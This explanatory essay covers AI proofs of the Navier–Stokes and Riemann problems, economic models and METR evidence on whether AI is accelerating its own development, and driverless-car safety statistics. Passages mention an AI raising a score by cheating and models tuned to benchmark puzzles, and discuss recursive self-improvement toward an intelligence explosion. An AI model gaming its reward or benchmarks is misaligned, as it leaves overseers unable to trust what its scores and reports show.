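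About 10,000 AI agents found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). According to OpenAI's figures, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents needed 88 hours, sent one another 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, an average of 13 million each. If all of them ran the whole time, they did about 100 years of continuous work in total. At the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that many tokens would cost about $6.5 million.

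People chose the problem, and they had reason to think it was within reach. OpenAI launched the agents after hearing a rumour on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved. It later realised that the rumour was about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University. The two had spent almost a year on related problems, using both Claude and OpenAI's models, and had made a breakthrough in mid-August.

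Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about credit. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their sessions, which contained all their drafts, and says he got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, and that the two proofs differ significantly. It first said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. However, it has also said that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced this model. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger result, in which the fluid blows up without an outside force.

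Even if no data leaked, the rumour itself was useful. A mathematician who takes on a famous problem risks spending years on it for nothing, and news that someone has succeeded removes much of that risk. Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw can be enough to make someone set agents searching for it.

But a rumour and a large budget were not enough to solve every problem. OpenAI had its agents work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents used about 170 billion tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes, but OpenAI announced no other Millennium solution from that effort.

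### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeros of a certain function, and it limits how irregularly the prime numbers can occur. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes there are up to a number x. If the hypothesis is true, then for all but small values of x,

error in the estimate < √x × ln x ÷ 8π.

There are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion. The hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by less than 1.1 million, and the actual error is 38,263.

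Mathematicians had long since proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. One method, due to Sergei Stepanov, limits how many solutions an equation can have by constructing a polynomial that is zero at every solution, several times over. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. If there are N solutions and each is a zero m times, then

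N × m ≤ d,

so more repetition gives a tighter limit on N. The difficulty was to find something that plays the part of a repeated zero for whole numbers.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Alpöge's account of the proof. Alpöge had been combining two very different ideas in a simplified problem, and he guided Claude to the corresponding version of the real problem. This led them to theta lifts, a tool from another part of number theory that turns one kind of highly symmetric function into another. In a chain of these lifts, each one partly substitutes for a repeated zero. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, an idea Alpöge expected to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He says there were tens of such moments, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

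In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. An earlier attempt partly supports him because, according to Anthropic, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis when asked, though it did produce a related result. Alpöge's early choices seem to have made a large difference, though nobody has tested how far the newer model would get without them.

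People may also have been closer to a proof than anyone realised. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written, without AI, a manuscript of more than 900 pages that takes a different approach to the hypothesis. He says it is far from ready and has several problems.

### Many attempts and a reliable check

Alpöge's proof has 17 million lines, or 250,000 pages by Marcus's estimate. A referee who read 100 pages a day would need almost seven years to finish it. Alpöge and Claude wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that every step follows from definitions and earlier results. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

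A computer cannot check whether the theorem in the file is the one people care about, so experts still have to, as Yates (2026) stresses in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. Here that was easy, because Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that specialists had vetted. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent programs matched Alpöge's theorem to that statement, and several others accepted the proof. Two of the checkers have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. The communities certified the result within about a day.

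Easy checking makes it worthwhile to try many approaches at once. Suppose 10,000 agents each produce a proof and ten of the proofs are correct. Lean would pass only those ten, while a reviewer who wrongly approves 1% of the incorrect proofs would also pass about 100 of them.

The checker was less important to the search itself, at least for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's agents reached their solution before GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean and checking it, so they must have judged most of their ideas by ordinary mathematical reasoning. They could do this because a careful reader can find a mistake in a proof without an experiment, which means feedback in mathematics is quick even without special software.

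AI also benefits from knowing many fields. Williams recalls the mathematician Terence Tao saying in March 2026 that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. Alpöge's account sounds more like a new connection. Litt had told Epoch AI that models already knew more than people in some subjects, and that a new technique is arguably a combination of a hundred existing things. A model that has read widely has more things to combine, which helps if it can recognise which combinations are promising.

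### What became of Litt's obstacles

Developers mostly worked around the limits on context and planning. Litt had said that no model could do a task that takes a person six months, and he expected models to produce good mathematical research at about the same time as they could complete software projects of that length. OpenAI's agents divided the work, passed messages and finished in four days, so they never had to carry out a six-month plan. The work on the Riemann hypothesis lasted longer, but Alpöge set its direction.

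They also got around much of the problem of consistency, because a checker makes mistakes less damaging. Even a small error rate can ruin a long task if nobody catches the errors. But if a checker identifies each faulty step and the AI can retry it, an AI that gets 99.9% of steps right needs only about 1,001 attempts in total to complete a 1,000-step proof. Real errors are often harder to repair, since a step may fail because the whole approach is wrong.

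Data and creativity are closer to real gains in ability. DeepMind's AlphaProof had already shown that a model can generate millions of formal proofs to learn from, and similar practice probably helped later models. Litt also told Epoch AI that models had not succeeded at problems that require creativity. But Claude's suggestions about theta lifts are hard to describe as anything other than creative, and they came in number theory, one of the fields where Litt had found models weak.

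The problem of unclear rewards remains. A famous conjecture is a clear goal, so the agents never had to decide what was worth proving.

### What proofs leave out

Ord's August 2026 essay *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* is about that decision. Ord points out that machines took over numerical calculation and then much of algebra without ending mathematics, and he expects the same of proof. Mathematicians would still have to ask good questions and open new fields.

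Ord argues that finding a good question can take most of the effort. There are more possible statements that fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that settled one statement every microsecond would not reach Erdős's question about unit distances before the stars burned out. Mathematicians somehow find the important questions while considering almost none of the others. New fields can be rarer still. Ord thinks someone could have explained the basic ideas of curved, fractal and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet no one thought of them for another two thousand years.

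The number of possible proofs also grows very rapidly with length, and AI has learned to find good ones anyway, so the size of the search does not show that good questions are out of reach. Ord's more serious point is that developers have no good benchmark for questions, and so no clear reward for training a model to ask them. He concludes that there is very little evidence either way. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs came later, but they hardly affect his conclusion because both answered questions that people had asked. The related result that Claude found while failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis is a small sign that models can notice something worth proving, though that work also began with a human request.

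In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, object to how AI companies use famous problems as benchmarks. They accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields. But they say a solution used to be a sure sign of new insight, which mathematicians then discussed, simplified and taught. They argue that if companies rush out answers without explaining the ideas or crediting earlier work, people may understand less mathematics even as more theorems are proved.

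Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), that some human proofs already run to thousands of pages, too long for any one person to absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI's proofs in the same way. The Riemann proof gives some early support for this. Five days after the release, there was a version more than 200 times shorter, at 76,000 lines, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that computer checks confirmed it. A shorter proof is easier to study, but it is too early to say whether its methods will help with other problems.

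### How far the lesson carries

How hard a problem is for people turned out to be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, but AI went from solving contest problems to helping prove it in sixteen months. In the month of the proof, leading models still made mistakes on questions about pictures that most people find easy. Critics who expect AI to stall in some field therefore need a better reason than its difficulty for experts.

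Mathematics is unusual in other ways, however. A mathematician can work everything out from the definitions, without having to discover hidden facts or wait for experiments. Marcus adds that Mathlib contains over two million lines that people wrote over several years, and that medicine and business have nothing like it. He compares the Riemann proof to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world chess champion, which led to little outside chess. The comparison is not quite fair, since Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and runs shops. But Williams likewise thinks that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

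Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to work for anything that people can definitely test, including improvements to AI itself. Even if he is right, some tests are much slower than others. A computer can check a 17-million-line proof in half an hour, but a trial of a drug to prevent heart attacks has to run until enough patients have had heart attacks.

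## Whether AI research gets harder faster than AI speeds it up

Researchers can test many improvements to AI much faster than doctors can test a drug. They train a small model with the new method and compare it with one trained the old way, which may take only hours. If AI becomes good at this work, each model will help build the next, and progress could speed up without more people or chips. But ideas tend to get harder to find as a field matures, so whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger.

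### Eighteen times as many researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared progress in several industries with the research that produced it. The number of transistors on a computer chip had doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern known as Moore's law. By 2014, keeping that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by about 7% a year. Across the American economy, research productivity had halved about every 13 years.

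The 18-fold increase in research effort that critics of fast AI progress often cite has to be compared with what that effort produced. Over those four decades, research effort doubled about four times, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Chips did not do the research, so the extra transistors did not add to the research effort. If they had, and doubling a chip's transistors had doubled the research it did, the amount of research would have grown far faster than the difficulty of the problem.

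### When software does the research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard model by Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer can reach the same ability with half the computing, and let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ ÷ A^β.

The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to research effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A grows.

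With a fixed number of human researchers, progress slows down whenever β is above zero. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software that is twice as efficient lets those chips do twice as much research, R grows in proportion to A, and

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β).

For example, suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15, so the next doubling takes 13% less time. If the first doubling takes six months, the tenth takes less than two, and the formula implies infinitely many doublings within four years. Something would stop the process before then, but a great deal could happen first. If we swap the two values, progress never stops but keeps slowing down. Each doubling takes 15% more time than the last, and the tenth takes 21 months.

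In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. In the model, even full automation of research may not cause one, because if β is larger than λ, automated researchers run into harder problems faster than they improve.

### Estimating the two exponents

It is hard to estimate λ and β separately, but their ratio shows whether progress would speed up. When A has grown at a steady rate, effort must have risen just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, so

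λ ÷ β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R.

Progress accelerates if the ratio is above 1. The ratio is about 5 (21 ÷ 4) for chips and about a third for the American economy as a whole. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated the ratio for software and found about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, with wide margins of error.

For AI as a whole, Cunningham and colleagues use a ratio of 1, which is on the boundary. They assume that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, and that the number of researchers and the computing used for experiments have roughly tripled too.

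With a ratio of 1, the loop sustains itself only if research effort rises as fast as algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues measure ability on Epoch AI's capability index, where each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points. To sustain the loop, a 4.5-point gain would have to double research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI adds by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When the older model came out in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Staff at Anthropic later estimated that a newer model made them four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a compounded gain of about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very probably too high. They conclude that AI was not yet improving itself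 fast enough to sustain an acceleration, though each new model seems to help research more than the last.

This conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate by Ho of tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the required gain falls to between 7% and 8% per point, below the 9% they calculate. With Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, it rises to about 19%. Research effort may have grown faster recently, which would also raise the required gain. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

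### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

An AI that thinks of a better training method still has to test it with experiments. About 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and most of the rest went to experiments, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. If the number of experiments limits progress, a million extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips to run experiments on.

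The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of zero, people need the two inputs in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers. Suppose labour and computing matter equally at first, and a company then gets ten times as much labour but no more computing. Its total research effort changes as follows.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with ten times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
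|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | none |
| 2.6 | 4.6 times | none |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, using the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computing becomes cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company that can easily substitute computing for researchers should buy much more computing per researcher.

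Their simplest specification counts all research computing equally and gives an elasticity of 2.58, so extra labour could largely make up for a shortage of chips. The other assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading models of the day, so the same chips can run fewer of them as those models grow. It gives an elasticity of −0.10, effectively zero, which would mean that automated researchers could achieve almost nothing without more computing.

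Four companies over ten years are not enough data to choose between the two specifications. The choice depends on whether small experiments show what will work in large models. Gundlach and colleagues found that some improvements are worth more in larger training runs, which suggests that small experiments often don't show this. Cunningham and colleagues point out a possible way around the problem. Companies have been buying ever more computing, so their researchers had good reason to look for methods that suit large training runs. If computing stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that suit the computing they have.

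Better AI also earns more money, which companies can spend on more chips. But a company has to sell its products and build data centres before this helps its research, so this feedback loop is slower than the one from improving software.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most direct evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave them free use of its models but did not pay them.

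METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch capability index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

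METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of it, but thinks other factors probably mattered in late 2025. AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

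Outsiders cannot check how METR arrived at the figure of 80%. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed the estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of bottlenecks, saying it wanted to protect information that could help its competitors. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

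Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

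### What a doubled pace would require

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) calculates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

If computing grows no faster than before, any extra growth in effective compute has to come from better algorithms. In the simple scaling forecast, effective compute doubles about 3.5 times a year, with 1.9 doublings from computing and 1.6 from algorithms. At twice that pace, or 7 doublings a year, computing would still supply 1.9, so algorithms would have to supply 5.1, which is 3.2 times as many as before. Cotra's own assumptions give 2.5 to 3 times, or 2 to 3 times after allowing for uncertainty about METR's estimate.

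Experiments also need computing. If labour and computing matter equally and the elasticity between them is 1, research output grows with the square root of labour with computing fixed, so tripling output takes nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's best guess is that AI now helps Anthropic's researchers as much as giving them ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would help less, because much of the work has to happen in sequence.

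Staff at Anthropic gave a similar account, informally reporting that its internal models made them about 12 times as productive. Over 16 points on the index, a 12-fold gain would be almost 17% per point, enough to pass Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. But the internal models are stronger than Claude Opus 4.8, so the gain is spread over more points. If they score 29 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain is 9% per point, the same as before.

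METR's finding also bears on Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. The lower one implies that extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra computing, in which case AI could hardly have doubled Anthropic's pace. So either a shortage of computing has so far slowed research less than that estimate implies, or something other than AI caused most of the acceleration.

The blogger nostalgebraist proposes such a cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts that began in 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. AI agents were too weak then to have caused that change. The pace of improvement in Anthropic's models rose by a similar factor in late 2025. Since each company sped up once, Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same training method a year later.

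METR's lower figure for all developers is consistent with this explanation. METR's staff evidently thought the redacted evidence pointed to AI, but outsiders can't test either explanation against it. Another reader, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the scores also fit a single large jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

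People who see only released models have even less evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the estimate was about 1.7 before Anthropic disclosed scores for its latest internal models. Future scores may help to separate the explanations. A steady doubled pace would fit both, since AI's growing help might only offset the growing difficulty. If Anthropic's pace keeps rising without a new training method or faster growth in computing, that would be much stronger evidence that AI is responsible.

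### What the companies count

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published figures on how much of their research AI does. The agent success rates come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026). *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) quotes the figures for spending and for work that Claude leads. The count of code comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

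| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete unaided | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) | People choose which tasks to hand over |
| Daily agent use by the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers | about $1,000 (early summer 2026) | over $7,000 (late August 2026) | It measures cost, not results |
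| Anthropic's AI research work that Claude leads | under 1% (February 2026) | over 26% (August 2026) | It depends on what counts as leading |
| Code that a typical Anthropic engineer adds per day | 1 (2024, as the baseline) | 8 times as much (spring 2026) | It counts lines, not their value |

All four figures rose quickly, but none measures how much faster AI improves. Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. OpenAI's September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), says overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of agent use, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

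OpenAI's success rates also vary greatly by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of the complex programming tasks for the software that serves models to users. An overall success rate of 46% implies a time horizon of about three hours on OpenAI's own research work, but in early March METR had put the best model's horizon on METR's software tasks at about 12 hours.

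Anthropic's figure of 26% is also hard to reconcile with a 12-fold gain from handing over work alone. Even if the work that Claude leads took no human time, people would still do the other 74%, and total output would be only 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times what they produced without Claude. To reach 12-fold, Claude would also have to speed people up enormously in the work they still lead. That is possible, since an engineer can direct several agents at once, but the 26% figure is not evidence of it.

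A controlled experiment would be better evidence than either company's figures. METR ran one in early 2025 and found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower. It began a larger experiment that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that the results became unreliable. More programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The programmers who did take part were probably those AI helped least. Some also ran several agents at once, so nobody could tell how long any one task had taken.

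### From proving theorems to training models

Patel cites progress in mathematics as well as the companies' figures. In about two years, AI went from barely managing school contest problems to solving the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, and Patel expects AI research to follow. Patel agrees with Ord that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields. But AI solved Navier–Stokes without that ability, and Patel thinks AI research needs it even less than mathematics does.

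Patel argues that a machine that tries thousands of plausible ideas and keeps the successful ones would achieve more in AI research than in mathematics. AI companies mostly want methods that work, even if nobody can explain them. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, so a long list of settled conjectures may be worth little to them. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told Patel that someone could have invented the transformer two years before it appeared in 2017, because several of its components already existed. AI has been good at finding such combinations of existing ideas in mathematics.

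Cindy Wu raised the main objection, which Patel discusses in a later conversation about the essay. Before an AI can improve a score, someone has to choose a score that measures what people want and that the AI cannot raise by cheating. Wu says turning vague goals into such scores is most of the work of building AGI, and that it requires data and training environments that Patel assumes AI will simply produce.

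Patel replies that good scores for general progress already exist. The simplest is a model's loss on text it did not see in training. Developers can measure this loss exactly and already try to reduce it in pretraining. Others include how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar game and how many open mathematical problems it solves. Patel also argues that a better learning method improves many scores at once, because intelligence is general.

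This answer works well for pretraining, where developers can compare two methods on the same unseen text. It works less well for later stages of training, because developers can train a model on games like those in a test, as they probably did with ARC's puzzles, and raise its score without making it better at learning in general. Using many different scores makes this harder, but it doesn't help with qualities that nobody has learned to score, such as judgment about which question to study. AI agents already choose experiments more efficiently than experts when they have a score to improve, but they wrote poor papers when they had to decide what would count as an answer.

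Checking an idea also costs more in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can verify a proof of any length without running an experiment. But a training method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and a company can only be sure by paying for a large training run. So Patel's inference depends partly on whether small experiments are good enough, which is Whitfill and Wu's question.

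### The case for diminishing returns

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI is helping to improve itself, but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Naam expects AI to keep improving much faster than nearly any other technology, but without a sudden leap to superintelligence.

Naam uses Cunningham and colleagues' model, but their own figures of 9% and 15% put the loop at more than half the required strength. They and Naam differ largely over how much AI helps researchers. If the loop were 5 to 10 times too weak, as Naam argues, AI would have added only 1.5% to 3% to research productivity per point on the index. Over 16 points, that would make researchers 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, rather than the four times implied by 9% per point. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times,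 which is closer to Naam's view. Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains, but they use AI far more heavily and have access to stronger models.

Naam argued in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's November report weakens that argument, though one doubling of the pace is not runaway acceleration.

Naam's argument about resources is less affected. AI progress has stayed steady only because companies kept adding researchers and chips. A company that starts with 1,000 researchers and triples its staff every year would need 81,000 after four years, and it could hardly recruit that many. As hiring slows, AI has to make up for the lost growth in human effort before it can speed up progress. Some of the help that researchers now report getting from AI may therefore only maintain the old pace.

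Each added agent also helps less if all the agents depend on the same people and experiments. OpenAI's agents took on far more work in 2026, but much of their value depends on researchers who choose the tasks and judge the results. Cunningham and colleagues add that agents working alone on an algorithm often find the easy improvements quickly and then slow down.

AI may also improve only some steps in building a model. Suppose two steps use the same amount of computing, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total falls only to 50.5% of what it was, so the whole process becomes just under twice as efficient. Further work on the improved step then achieves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, because progress speeds up for a while and then slows until AI can improve the other step too. Some steps also have a limit. If a program already uses half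 of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

The share of tasks that agents complete can therefore be misleading. If an agent does 90% of the work instantly but people still need as long as before for the other 10%, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. This limit disappears only if AI learns to do the rest too, and METR's interviews suggest that this may have begun.

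Even a loop that sustains itself might not make AI better at everything, because the loop requires AI to be good at finding better algorithms, which is a fairly narrow ability. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to come first in programming, mathematics and other work that is easy to check, while AI improves slowly in messier fields. They say it could spread if an AI built to raise benchmark scores discovered a much more efficient way to learn, which would then help in other fields.

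Companies could settle much of this dispute by releasing data they already have, such as how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI agents. A company could also give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing, though this would be expensive. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve nearly as much as doubling both, a shortage of chips is unlikely to hold back automated research soon.

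## Cars, robots and medicines

Unlike most AI research, cars, household robots and medicines have to work among people, objects and living cells, which buying more chips does not speed up. Driverless cars have the longest record of the three, including many missed forecasts.

### Early promises and rare situations

Google began its self-driving project in 2009. In 2012 Sergey Brin, one of the company's founders, predicted that ordinary people would have access to driverless cars within five years. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he expected a million Tesla robotaxis within about a year. None of these predictions came true on time. Google's project, by then a separate company called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in a few suburbs of Phoenix in late 2020.

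Cars could drive themselves in ordinary traffic years before that. But streets have a long tail of rare and sometimes dangerous situations, just as text has a long tail of rare skills. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her too, stopped, and then started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the next year.

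A rare event can also affect a whole fleet at once. In December 2025, a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights. Waymo's software could treat a dark light as a stop sign, but it often sent remote staff a request to confirm. So many requests arrived together that cars stood waiting and blocked traffic. But Waymo can correct such a fault in every car with one update, which nobody can do for human drivers.

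Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving AI team until 2022, gave a rule of thumb for these delays in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. A system that works 90% of the time has one "nine", a system that works 99% of the time has two, and each additional nine takes about as much work as the one before. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there. He also recalled a perfect ride in one of Google's cars around 2014, when most of the work was still to be done.

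Such rides misled people because even an unsafe car can usually get through one. A car that makes one dangerous mistake every 100 miles will complete a ten-mile demonstration without a mistake about 90% of the time. If the target is one mistake in 10 million miles, its error rate must still fall tenfold five times. At two years per tenfold cut, that takes ten years.

Karpathy's rule is an engineer's impression, not a measurement. Steps that require the same amount of work can also take different amounts of time. A situation that is ten times as rare takes ten times as many miles to encounter, so progress depends on how fast a company's mileage grows.

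### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

Developers also had to show that their cars were safe, which takes a surprising amount of driving. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how much for the research organisation RAND. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If R is the chance of completing one mile without a death, then at the human rate

R = 1 − 0.0000000109.

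A car that is exactly as dangerous as a human driver has a chance of Rⁿ of completing n miles without a death. To be 95% confident that a car with a clean record is safer than that, we need the chance of such luck to fall to 5%:

Rⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln R ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Google had 55 cars at the time, and they had driven about 1.3 million miles since 2009. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test-driving them before release.

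Fleets have since grown so much that driving 275 million miles no longer looks hopeless. Waymo (2026) reports driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, its cars match Google's first 1.3 million miles in less than two and a half days and reach 275 million in about 16 months.

However, that figure assumes no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. The Waymo was not to blame, but statistics for human drivers also include crashes they didn't cause. By the same method, a fleet with one death needs about 435 million miles.

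More precise questions take far longer to answer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a death rate like the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Reliably detecting a 20% improvement on human drivers would take 11 billion miles, or more than 50 years at Waymo's current pace. The human rate also changes in the meantime. It has fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

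Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. In Waymo's cities, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. At that rate, the formula requires only 14 million miles without such a crash, which Waymo drives in three and a half weeks.

### 271 million driverless miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same places.

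| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |

In the first row, the cars had about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Crashes with injuries at junctions were 96% rarer than with human drivers. Rear-end collisions with injuries were only 48% rarer, and a car can't always avoid being hit from behind.

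Waymo did this analysis itself, but it has to report its crashes to the federal road-safety agency, and it publishes the report numbers so that others can repeat the comparison. Human drivers fail to report many crashes. Waymo corrects for this in the figure for all injuries but not in the other two, which probably makes its record look worse than it is. The human figures leave out motorways but include drunk and distracted drivers, so a careful driver would do better than the table suggests. That could explain part of the difference, but it is very unlikely to explain a 95% reduction.

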